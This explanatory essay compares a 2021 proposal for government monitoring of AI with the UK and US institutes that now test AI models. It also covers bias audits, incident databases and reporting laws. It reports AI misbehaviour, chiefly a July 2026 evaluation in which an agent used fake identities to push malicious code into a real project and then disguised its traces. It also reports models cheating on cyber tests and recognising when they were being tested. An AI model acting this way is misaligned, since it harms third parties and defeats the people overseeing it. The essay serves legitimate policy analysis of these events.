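# Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 Proposal for Government Monitoring of AI, Compared with the AI Safety Institutes

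## What the 2021 paper proposed

AI governance is the laws, standards and institutions through which societies try to steer artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on knowing what AI systems can do and where people use them, and companies hold most of that knowledge. At the end of August 2021, Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* proposed that governments continuously gather this information themselves, as they already do for prices or road traffic. The working paper shows what two people close to the field wanted from government before the UK and the US began founding public institutes to test AI models in 2023.

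Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jack Clark had worked on policy at OpenAI and had recently co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company and one of the kind that governments would be measuring.

### Origins and diagnosis

The core idea appeared two and a half years before the paper, in *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, which Clark co-wrote. GPT-2 was a language model that had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Near its end, the announcement recommends that governments monitor the spread and social impact of AI more systematically and measure how its capabilities progress, so that laboratories have better evidence when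 deciding what to publish and governments have better evidence when making policy.

Clark had forgotten writing this when looking back at GPT-2 five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). Clark conceded there that the misuses OpenAI had predicted came much later than expected and did less damage, and had grown wary of licences for AI developers and of new regulatory bureaucracies. Clark still supported monitoring, and listed the 2021 paper among several attempts since GPT-2 to advance it. Clark now argued that people differ over AI policy largely because they differ over how fast particular capabilities will arrive, so tracking those capabilities is useful whoever turns out to be right.

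Whittlestone and Clark base their 2021 case on four areas in which AI had recently caught governments by surprise and caused them trouble: facial recognition spreading through private firms such as Clearview AI, deepfake video, harmful biases in vision and language systems already in use, and recommendation algorithms that radicalise people on platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. They blame many of these difficulties, at least in part, on poor information. Governments learned about AI by methods such as calling experts together, which Whittlestone and Clark consider too irregular and too slow. They grant in a footnote that an expert meeting can be the best tool when little is known or a field has just changed quickly, but they think a government needs a continuous flow of data to notice when a meeting is needed.

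The proposal depends on outsiders being able to measure AI, and Whittlestone and Clark give reasons to think they can. Researchers already had standard scores for many tasks, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tended to post their papers online for free, so anyone could count publications by topic. The technologies that troubled governments in 2021 had spent well over a decade in research and development, so they had not appeared without warning. Work on "scaling laws", the regular relations between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, also gave a rough idea of how systems not yet built would perform. Whittlestone and Clark compare this with Moore's law, which let policymakers plan for the computing power that a given sum would buy in a given year.

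### What to measure

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces our expected uncertainty about something, a definition they take from a business book by Douglas Hubbard. This covers much more than putting a number on a model's ability. It also includes finding out how many hospitals use a certain kind of system and checking whether a company obeys an existing rule. A government would start with a question, which it might find by asking its departments what they need to know. It would then look for a tool it can use to answer the question and, if there is none, pay someone to make one.

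Monitoring is measurement repeated over time to show changes. A government that monitors several areas of AI can also compare trends between them, which the paper calls meta-monitoring. In the paper's example from computer security, a government might act to restore the balance if AI for attack were developing much faster than AI for defence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, used the paper's definitions of measurement and monitoring, with credit, in its 2023 advice to the UK government, *Keeping an eye on AI*.

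Under the proposal, governments would measure both AI systems already in use and capabilities still under development. They would test systems in use for bias, for "dual use" capabilities that serve harmful as well as harmless ends, and for a lack of robustness, meaning that a system stops working properly when conditions change. Where no good test exists, governments would fund one. They might, for instance, collect recordings of regional accents to find out which speakers a speech-recognition product serves badly. Whittlestone and Clark admit that such datasets are not enough to assess a system's effects on society, which also depend on how it interacts with social forces.

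Governments would track new capabilities mostly through published research. Paper counts show which areas researchers are focusing on; computer vision, for example, made up 31.7 per cent of AI preprints in 2020. Scores on widely used tests show which areas are progressing. Whittlestone and Clark believe that anyone following such scores in computer vision could have anticipated commercial face recognition and audited it before deployment. This argument relies on hindsight, since they do not show how many false alarms the same method would have raised.

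Test scores can also mislead. For image recognition, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments track results on ImageNet alongside results on harder variants that researchers had made, one with naturally confusing photographs and one with cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. The comparison would show whether the robustness of vision systems was keeping up with their accuracy on the original. Progress in robotics was harder to track because physical trials are expensive and difficult to compare between laboratories, so they wanted governments to create new tests. They also proposed monitoring inputs, because a jump in money, data or compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) may give an earlier warning than any score.

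### From a single audit to a continuous stream

The paper's most detailed example, bias in software that analyses faces, starts with an academic audit. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. They first examined existing test sets, including one released by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, and found that 79.6 per cent of the people in it had lighter skin. They therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers then ran the portraits through the services and calculated the errors for each group.

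Overall, between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent of the services' answers were correct. But the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8 per cent at Microsoft, 34.5 per cent at Megvii and 34.7 per cent at IBM, while for lighter-skinned men it never exceeded 0.8 per cent. Because the European portraits tended to be better quality than the African ones, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where image quality was high and skin types varied widely, and found much the same pattern. Their study needed no inside help from the companies.

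Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, examined how the companies had responded to the publicity. Within seven months of the audit, all three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The study also tested Amazon and Kairos, which Whittlestone and Clark wrongly list among the companies in the 2018 audit, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The contrast suggests that companies improve their products when their bad results are published, but it does not prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier and they may have been improving as well.

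The next step in the example is a government test on a far larger scale. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) report that NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications and border crossings. The algorithms also performed a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The NIST team complained that people had wrongly cited studies of gender classification as evidence about face recognition.

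False positives, in which the software matches two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. False negatives, in which it fails to match two pictures of one person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, although several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. A few highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false positives. Because products differed so much, a buyer or a regulator would learn little from an industry average, and NIST added more than 1,200 pages of charts with results for each algorithm.

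Whittlestone and Clark class both studies as periodic audits. They wanted governments to test deployed systems continuously instead. Officials would then see which products fall short of a known standard, and companies would have a lasting reason to improve them. Vendors keep updating their systems with new data, so a product may have changed since it passed a test last year. To protect privacy, testers would use existing sets of photographs rather than gather new ones.

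Each study is only a partial model for this. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products on sale, but their work was a single audit with one follow-up. NIST's testing programme is ongoing, but it covers only algorithms that developers choose to submit. Some of these are prototypes, and NIST does not test the finished commercial products built on them. To get the stream described in the paper, a government would have to test the finished products at something like NIST's scale and repeat the tests after every significant update.

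### What governments would do with the results

Whittlestone and Clark expect measurement to give governments influence as well as information, and the six uses they describe involve both. The most direct is checking whether deployed systems comply with regulation, such as the AI law the European Union had just proposed. A government could also publish rankings of the fairest or most energy-efficient systems, for example, which would help buyers and embarrass the companies ranked lowest. Agreed measures would also make impact assessment and assurance more rigorous. No standard method existed at the time, and Whittlestone and Clark worried that companies would end up assessing their own systems.

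Monitoring could also help a government compare its country's AI research and industry with those of others, find weak spots, and look for partners abroad. It could help direct research money too. A field with fast progress and few researchers may be a good opportunity, while one with many papers and little progress may need targeted help to get past an obstacle. Finally, monitoring could provide early warning. Whittlestone and Clark point out that training language models with more compute increases their potential for benefit and harm, so knowing who uses very large amounts of compute would show who is likely to release a powerful system next.

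Whittlestone and Clark feared that a government might pay for a "measurement body" that has no connection to the right parts of government and does not produce the information that particular decisions require. They therefore advised starting with small pilot projects that each answer a clear policy need and have identified officials waiting for the result, and they suggested eight such projects.

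| Policy need | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing harmful bias in machine-learning models | Survey whom AI datasets represent and whom they leave out, then fund new data to fill the gaps |
| Knowing how competitive a nation's AI sector is | Analyse publications and technical results for strengths and weaknesses |
| Following progress in areas that matter for policy | Hold competitions, for example to find flaws in widely used vision systems or to test industrial robots |
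| Speeding up progress and commercial use | Fund better assessment methods in commercially important areas |
| Understanding how AI may change people's jobs | Track the use of AI for particular economic tasks |
| Keeping policymakers aware of harms | Record concrete cases of harm nationally, much as the non-profit Partnership on AI does in its incident database |
| Understanding deployment sector by sector | Monitor adoption, for example by counting deployed systems |
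| Knowing whom to regulate and where to intervene | Monitor who controls talent, computing resources and data |

Most of these resemble the work of a statistics office more than that of a testing laboratory. None of them involves a government examining an AI model before its release.

### Who does the work, and with what access

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to have a central role in the monitoring. Officials would set each project's objectives, and the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, search tools and indexes) would stay within government. This would make the results fit the decisions they were meant to inform, bring people able to analyse advanced technology into the civil service, and make the state less dependent on others. Universities and companies could do part of the work, especially where it needed deep technical expertise, and so could bodies with close links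 to government, such as the UK's National Physical Laboratory. The proposal could be as small as extra money for existing teams or as ambitious as a new department. Whittlestone and Clark put off detailed recommendations until they had talked to policymakers.

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say they imagine governments regularly analysing what is commercially available, with no more information than "a standard customer could expect to get", and are not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. Governments therefore could not examine an unreleased model, its training data or the developer's own test results. They would have to learn about unreleased work from publications, and the paper suggests estimating compute by reading research papers.

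That method depends on developers publishing the details. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, then the company's flagship model, did not disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute, or how its dataset was built. The institute went further than the 2021 footnote and urged the government to ask leading laboratories to inform it when they begin large training runs.

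Whittlestone and Clark write that some monitoring for national security will rely on classified data that only governments hold, or could involve companies and governments privately sharing confidential information about emerging threats. They don't set terms for this sharing, so it is unclear whether it would ever cover an unreleased model.

They were more definite about the cost of doing nothing, and predicted that some version of three developments would follow over the coming years if governments did not adopt a proposal like theirs:

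- Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI that imposes costs on other people, and governments would not have the tools to respond.
- The information asymmetry between governments and the private sector, the gap between what each knows about AI, would widen. Deployments would take policymakers unpleasantly by surprise, and hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws would follow.
- Others would step in to fill the gap, most likely organisations funded by the private sector, with measurement schemes that serve narrow commercial interests and not the public's.

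## How the UK and US institutes test AI models

In July 2023, two years after the paper, Clark wanted governments to have more access to AI than a standard customer has. The UK had just set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with about £100 million, headed by the technologist Ian Hogarth. Clark's essay *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* ranked the things the taskforce might work on. Clark wrote the essay while on leave from Anthropic, presented it as a personal view, and thanked Whittlestone for feedback.

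| Priority in 2023 | Task | Nearest idea in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Be able to put any question to any frontier model | Only the access that a standard customer gets |
| High | Test models for dangerous uses and for misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) | Tests of deployed systems for bias, robustness and dual use |
| Medium | Test for effects on society, report on the state of the field every six months, study evaluation itself, suggest regulation | Most of the eight pilot projects |
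| Low | Give grants | Paying for new tests and datasets where none exist |

Access came first because Clark thought the taskforce could do nothing useful without it. With access, officials could check what OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind claimed about their models and find out whether freely available models could cause serious harm. They could also test models before release, and Clark imagined a government agreeing to a release only if its own experts could first check the model for a particular misuse. About 90% of the work would need only an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Staff would need the weights, the learned numbers that make a model run, only for models without an API.

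Clark ranked social effects and state-of-the-field reports lower because Stanford University, the Partnership on AI and others already worked on them. Such reports can also look like policy work while changing very little. A government had a clearer advantage in testing for misuse, where it could check a model's answers against classified information. Clark warned that such testing would be difficult. Officials often assumed that good tests for fairness or biological risk already existed, and they would at least learn otherwise if a public body struggled to build them.

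### The two institutes

In November 2023 the UK government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which built on the taskforce's work. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives AISI the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark wanted monitoring to achieve. The document lists four areas for evaluation: capabilities that could help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. But AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so it lacks the power that Clark's example assumed.

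In June 2023 the department in charge of the institute employed one AI researcher, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Clark had planned for a total staff of 15 to 20. In February 2025 the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute, which has the same initials, and dropped bias from its focus.

The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a small and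 unsettled organisation that has stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent body has been acting director since.

The same report puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the UK institute's government backing as £360 million, or about $480 million, but doesn't state the period it covers. The figures agree if the money covers about six years. Both come from news reports, not government accounts, so they are approximate. Even so, the US, which has most of the leading developers, clearly spends far less on its centre than the UK spends on its institute.

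### How a test works

Neither institute can require a developer to provide a model, so a pre-deployment test starts with an agreement. The US centre has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements dating from 2024. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to AISI, the UK government has memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

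The testers choose which models to examine partly by the amount of compute used in training, although AISI accepts that this rule could miss dangerous systems. AISI also tests models after release, to see how they perform in use and to have a baseline for judging new ones.

Next, the developer gives the testers access to the model, which can be much broader than a customer's. In its computer security tests, AISI can switch off the developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, to find out what the model can do without them.

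The tests differ by domain. In the simplest, a model answers hundreds of questions and software scores the answers. Others set a task for an agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps without help. In computer security, AISI uses short tasks that each need a particular skill, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the agent has to attack. Government specialists, including the National Cyber Security Centre, work with the institute.

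How the testers set up a task affects the score. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when they are allowed to use more computing power, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score may therefore be low because the agent had too little computing power, or high because it cheated, and testers have to examine the record of what the agent did to find out.

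AISI then passes its findings to the developer, which can use them to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The last step is publication, which the two countries now handle differently. The UK institute regularly publishes results and methods. The White House had no plans in August 2026 to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

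The institutes used to carry out such tests together. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026 after Anthropic gave it access. It published its findings six days after the company announced the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of the institute's test ranges, The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with initial access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding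 in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The result therefore does not mean that the model could break into a well-defended company three times out of ten.

### From measurement to monitoring

In the 2021 paper's sense, a single test of this kind is a measurement, and running comparable tests on successive generations of models is monitoring. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, uses such tests to compare models released between 2022 and October 2025. By AISI's measurements, models succeeded at fewer than 5 per cent of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40 per cent two years later. In computer security, they went from apprentice-level tasks in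 2023 to their first expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years' experience, in 2025.

In July 2026 AISI used its cyber tests to compare closed models, which stay on their developers' systems, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot take the model back or stop people removing the safeguards. Defenders can therefore use the lag between the two groups to estimate how long they have before attackers can use today's best capabilities without restrictions.

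AISI based the comparison partly on 70 short tasks. It had 96 by then but used the smaller set so it could compare the results with those of earlier models. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

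The headline figure fits GLM-5.2 better than the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking, so its lag there was more than seven months. AISI treats results from ranges like this one as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

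The comparison also did not show that open models could match the jump that closed models made in April 2026. That July, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse in computer security than the most recent frontier models.

A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker using a weaker model could afford many more attempts on the same budget.

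The comparison of open and closed models is close to the 2021 paper's meta-monitoring, but both trends concern attack. Tests on a simulated network without defenders can't measure how fast defence is improving.

A test also stops being useful for comparing the best models once they can all pass it. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range that AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). The institute has to keep building harder tests while keeping enough of the old ones to compare models across years.

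### The dispute over access

This testing depends on developers choosing to share their models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, explains that a US executive order in June 2026 provided for a voluntary preview of certain models by the US government before any other "trusted partner" sees them.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of US organisations without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

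Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that the developers were American companies. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

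Soon afterwards, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, attributes the news to the Telegraph alone. The companies and Trump's representatives had not responded to questions.

Critics drew different conclusions from the episode. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought the UK could not seriously base its AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

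McBride's point limits what Newton-Rex's remedy could do. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not make the US government allow the model's export. In June the US had already cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models through temporary export restrictions. AISI is also not asking for compulsory powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, offers developers expertise and says that AISI does not seek to mandate requirements.

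### The incident of July 2026

Testing a dangerous capability can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents in one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The team was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to give them the same means as a capable human attacker.

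In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Most were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

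AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Nobody had been watching the runs live. The institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The task was difficult, and errors in some prompts led agents to believe they could not solve it as intended. The instructions also did not forbid deceiving people or using the internet for anything beyond the task. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts only partly explain the misbehavior. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

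AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and changed how it designs the tests and their environments.

Testers other than AISI also had trouble. That August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testers had found its models going beyond the intended limits of a test. In *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that better instructions could always prevent this, but still considered such testing essential.

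AISI could not establish when the Mythos 5 agent understood that its actions were real and when it might have thought they were part of a fictional test. Good results are uncertain too, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In an experiment AISI reported in April 2026, an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on AISI's pre-deployment tests to report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected.

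### The international network

The institutes discuss these problems in an international network they established in 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, compared testing tools and the difficulties of evaluating agents, and completed their first joint guidance on good practice.

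The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety" and adds measurement, the central idea of the 2021 paper. China and India have also formed institutes of this kind, according to The Star, but neither country is a member. Chinese companies nevertheless make all three open-weight models that AISI examined in July 2026.

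## Who tracks harms, adoption and computing power

Most of Whittlestone and Clark's pilot projects were about AI in society, and the UK and US institutes do little of that work. Statistics offices, standards bodies, regulators, charities and AI companies now each do some of it.

### Bias and the ranking of products

The UK government renamed its institute in February 2025 and stated in the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. However, the institute's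 founding document had listed effects on society as one of four areas for evaluation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The US government moved in the same direction. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March include an instruction to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

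The European Union leaves most of the measuring to developers. A July 2026 amendment to its AI Act lets them process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but doesn't require developers of most systems to look for it. The Act does require developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, to examine their data for bias, but the amendment postponed that requirement to December 2027 at the earliest.

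Face recognition is still the area where public measurement of bias comes closest to the 2021 proposal. Whittlestone and Clark used a 2019 study from NIST's testing programme as an example. Each developer can submit a new algorithm to the programme as often as every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, and NIST publishes the results in a table, *FRTE Demographics*. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold for a match so that the software wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of photographs overall. It then calculates the rate separately by sex, for five age groups and for five regions of birth, and divides the worst group's rate by the best group's. This lets buyers rank products by fairness as well as accuracy. But in June 2026 the table still dated from March 2025, which is slow for something meant to keep up with software updates.

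In July 2026 NIST began to apply the same approach to other kinds of AI through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations contribute a dataset and a task, and developers contribute models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and will publish a leaderboard with each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty. Keeping the data secret matters because a model can do well on a public test if it saw the answers in training, a weakness of existing tests that the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2023.

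AITE is still small. It started with results for one model on three tests, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but its four phases of growth have no dates and depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. As with face recognition, developers choose whether to submit anything. AITE extends neutral testing on hidden data to new fields, but it does not yet compare results between groups of people, as the face-recognition work did to measure bias.

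### Harms in the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the largest official effort to record harms from AI, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses news reports. An "incident" is an event in which AI contributed to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

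The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that is nearly all automated. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the daily events involve AI. One language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies the individual articles and changes an event's label if most of its articles fit a different one. A model then writes a summary, notes the type and severity of harm, and checks the ten most similar existing entries for duplicates. The OECD does not verify the news reports. One part of the document says the monitor finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and another part says 30.

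On 2 December 2026 the monitor, the OECD's *AIM*, held about 19,500 entries, but the newest ones show that the total is a poor measure of harm. One entry lists the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 models on the UK institute's hardest cyber range as an incident, although the range is a simulation and nobody was hurt. The monitor's software had combined this with a real break-in at Canadian government networks, which also seems to have its own entry. The entries listed as hazards include a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that asset prices will collapse and a plan to put a data centre into orbit.

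Even an accurate count of incidents would not give the rate of harm, because nobody knows how often people use AI without trouble. The OECD notes that incidents are getting more media attention but make up a falling share of all AI news. Both trends could occur whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous. Press reports also miss harms that journalists never hear about. Someone who loses a benefit because of faulty software, for example, may never learn that software was involved.

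Records based on news coverage also reflect editors' priorities. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared English-language coverage in six countries and found that the risks receiving attention differ between countries, and between left- and right-leaning outlets in the US. The AI Incident Database, the non-profit project that Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to imitate, has the same problem because it also compiles press reports. Its incident count rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, but TIME attributes part of the growth to greater media interest.

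News monitoring works better for noticing new kinds of harm, such as the first voice-cloning scams, and for seeing which subjects are gaining attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, for example, sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some are getting a larger share of the coverage over time and others a smaller one.

### Compulsory reports

A legal duty to report can uncover cases that never reach the press. The EU has two such duties and California has one.

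| Duty | Who reports to whom | What they report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, mostly to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Probably no practical effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents involving those models | In force since August 2025 |
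| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | In force since January 2026 |

Article 73 comes closest to the 2021 idea of a national record of concrete harms, and the European Commission (2025) designed its draft guidance to match the OECD's framework where possible. However, the July 2026 amendment postponed the section of the Act that defines high-risk systems. That section now applies from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, according to the European Union's *Article 113*, and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the amendment. Neither text postpones Article 73 by name, but its duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it can hardly bind anyone before the definition applies.

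California's reporting duty is already in effect, but it covers far fewer harms. The state counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A biased recruitment tool or a deepfake scam would not qualify. CalMatters (2025) points out that the law also leaves out the systems governments use to profile people, which can lead to accusations of fraud or the loss of services.

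Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, as the National Law Review explains. No customer could get that information, so here California's access goes well beyond what Whittlestone and Clark requested.

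The public sees almost none of this information, because the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. Officials can pass them to the governor, legislators and the federal government, and the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027. Researchers and most officials therefore still depend on the press for information about everyday harms.

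### Adoption and jobs

Official statistics on adoption have improved more than those on harm. The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which produces new figures every two weeks. The bureau divides its sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and sends the questionnaire to each group in turn, so each firm answers about four times a year.

From September 2023 the bureau used the survey to ask businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. At first just under 4 per cent of firms said yes, and by the summer of 2025 between 9 and 10 per cent did. In late 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share rose to roughly 18 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. The new question is better, but its results aren't directly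 comparable with the earlier ones, which complicates monitoring as the 2021 paper defines it.

The survey gives results by industry and by state, much as the pilot on adoption suggested. But it counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its whole customer service. Because most firms are small, the share of firms using AI can also be quite different from the share of workers using it. The regular question also doesn't identify the tasks people use AI for, which the pilot on jobs was meant to track, and the best-known data on those tasks come from an AI company.

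### Computing power and other inputs

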